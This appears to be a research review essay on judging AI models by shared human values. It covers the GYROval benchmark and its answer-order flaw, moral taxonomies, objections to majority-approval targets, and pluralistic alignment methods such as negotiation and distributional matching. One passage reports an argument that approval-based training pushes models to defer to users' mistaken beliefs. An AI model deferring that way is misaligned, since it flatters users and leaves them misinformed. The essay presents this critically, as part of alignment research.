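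Twenty models answered in four roles: adviser, agent acting for a user, someone choosing on another person's behalf, and judge of other people's behaviour. On average, they picked the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time as agents and 80% as judges. The rate varied almost as much by topic, at 76% for family scenarios and 55% for scientific ones.

The models' rankings were more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings in the four roles with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones. W was 0.74 for emancipation and 0.51 for secular values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both dimensions. In the middle of the table, T-Lite moved from 19th to 4th on emancipation when its role changed. The benchmark can therefore identify the models at the extremes, but small differences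 in rank mean little.

A flaw in the order of the answer options could affect even the extremes. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could automatically identify the secular or emancipative option, it came second. They kept the order fixed in the main experiment, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look more secular and emancipative than it is. They report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have its sample size or results.

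GYROval has no human answers to compare with a model's, and Didenko and colleagues decline to place models on a map of countries. Countries' positions on such maps come from a statistical analysis of survey answers, while a model's score is a percentage of choices, so the two are in different units. GYROval therefore can't show whether a model is close to shared human priorities.

### Which yardsticks do evaluations use?

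Most evaluations compare priorities, though often with those of a particular population rather than those that people share worldwide. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models with a nationally representative sample and found that the gap grew as models became more capable. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a test of whether naming a country moves a model's answers towards those of the country's people. Four models answered 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of country and language. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists several earlier studies of this kind, including one that compared GPT-3.5 with people in 65 nations.

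Zheng et al. and Han et al. compare AI with shared structure rather than shared priorities. In the study of directions inside models, any trace of the circle came from what the two kinds of value direction had in common, not from their differences.

No published evaluation appears to score models by how common each moral is across societies. The closest tool, *MoVa*, identifies which of the seven cooperative morals a text involves, but not whether the text is for or against them.

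Other researchers use a taxonomy without treating human answers as the standard. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses the moral foundations as a checklist so that its test covers different kinds of moral problem, in settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses Schwartz's nineteen values as the categories and each user's own profile as the target. A language model rates from 1 to 6 how strongly a response expresses each value, and is told to ignore the names of values. A response that claims to support benevolence gets no credit for the claim unless it recommends helping someone. This precaution is sensible because models tend to state their values openly.

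### Does common approval make a good target?

Some researchers infer what AI should respect from what people share. *MoralBench* (2024) evaluates models on the moral foundations, which it describes as "essential and universal in human society". *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) cites the same foundations while calling for a general ethical baseline for AI agents. Even if the foundations were universal, the claim that AI should respect them would need a separate argument.

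The basic objection is that people can agree and be wrong, as many societies once were about slavery. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, give the present-day example of places where people see bribes as an ordinary way to get things done. Training a model on local preferences there would push it toward helping users pay them. They propose training AI for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Cultures could still differ in tone, conventions and the many value trade-offs that respect those limits. Kazeev and Phan don't derive the limits from survey answers, and they admit that laws can conflict with honesty, as when a government requires models to endorse false claims.

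Averages can also lose minority views. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that one moderate answer may hide several groups with incompatible values. In a statement-sorting study by Zheng and colleagues, the typical sort of the largest group puts one statement about independent thinking in the lowest of nine columns (−4), while the next largest group's puts it at +2 and the smallest group's at −3. The average weighted by group size is about −2.5, so a model trained towards it would treat the statement as unimportant, the opposite of the second group's view. Wu and Piper point out that cultures differ most in how much they endorse less popular values such as power. Moving every model towards the most popular values would therefore remove much of what distinguishes one culture from another.

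This objection applies more to simple averaging than to some other ways of combining opinions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that developers could, in principle, combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement and represent minority views.

An AI system also has a different role from a person. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, not those of "human normativity writ large". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds that people may apply the norms of a human role, such as a friend's, to an AI that imitates it, even though a company provides the AI and has its own relationship with the user. The large differences between roles in GYROval suggest that a single target for all roles would be too crude.

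Deference and bravery show the problem most clearly. Among people, deference can settle a conflict before anyone gets hurt, but an assistant that defers to a user's mistaken belief is unhelpful. Kazeev and Phan argue that training on human approval already pushes models toward such deference. Bravery in people involves risking their own safety, but an AI agent that acts boldly with someone else's money or computer puts that person at risk. A model can still value both traits when it gives advice.

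### What shared values are good for

The case for judging AI by shared values is strongest when those values set only a modest minimum. A model that told people in general to neglect their relatives or never repay a debt would contradict the values of nearly every society on record, and it is hard to think of a good reason to build one. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers can't assume global consensus but can still avoid relativism by protecting the conditions that any community needs to deliberate about morality.

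*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that complex ethical systems rest on a shared human core. People feel violations of rules particular to their own culture as strongly as violations of shared rules, and they don't easily notice which are which. This is a good reason not to treat local rules as optional. But some rules could still be shared without people noticing, and researchers can look for them by comparing the records of different societies.

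A minimum standard based on the six most widely recorded cooperative morals would have serious gaps, because they don't clearly rule out lying or unprovoked attacks on strangers. Most people would think it more important for an assistant to respect these limits than to be brave.

Shared categories also help people discuss their differences. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) recounts the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's argument that people from different cultures could not communicate without cultural universals. Wiredu also thought that people everywhere share a principle of due concern for others. His argument about communication supports shared concepts more than shared rankings.

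A taxonomy can also reveal what a developer's list of principles leaves out. A team that thinks mostly about harm and rights might notice that its list omits family duty and the sacred. But a taxonomy can be parochial too. *Culture in the Code* (2026) notes that anthropologists imposed categories on communities that had no part in writing them, and mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. Schwartz's circle fits best in wealthy countries, so when a local list doesn't match it, the flaw may be in either one.

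### Targets that allow disagreement

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build models that serve people with different values, without first settling on one set of values for everyone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises three versions of this idea. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers to a question. Steerable pluralism means taking on a particular perspective when asked. Distributional pluralism means giving different answers in the same proportions as a population does.

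Each version of pluralism needs something different from a taxonomy. A steerable model needs the structure of values to fill in the rest of the perspective it takes on. A distributional model needs the priorities of a specific population and how widely its members differ. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes combining models of separate communities, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, weighted by their share of the population. For Overton pluralism, developers have to decide which answers are reasonable, and a record of what most societies approve of could help them avoid ruling out a view only because it is unfamiliar to them.

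Matching the distribution of a population's answers may not help an individual user, who sees one answer at a time. If Americans are evenly divided over a question, a model that gives each side's answer half the time matches the distribution, but no single user learns that people disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a conflict between values should be visible in the conversation itself.

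Another option is to negotiate. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on survey answers from eight countries and had pairs of them negotiate over contested topics. Each model's proposals scored higher if they stayed close to its original position, resembled the other side's position and avoided repetition. Ordinary debates between the models shifted towards the values of English-speaking countries, while the negotiated positions were more balanced. Even so, each side kept only 56% of its original labels on Schwartz's ten values, compared with 50% in ordinary debates. Both sides were language models, so the experiment can't show what people in Iraq and the United States would accept.

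*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also describes Collective Constitutional AI, a method that draws a model's principles from public deliberation. A taxonomy could help set the agenda for these discussions. If participants left out a moral recorded in most societies, the organisers could ask whether they meant to. Participants might well have meant to leave out an assistant's deference to its users, for example.
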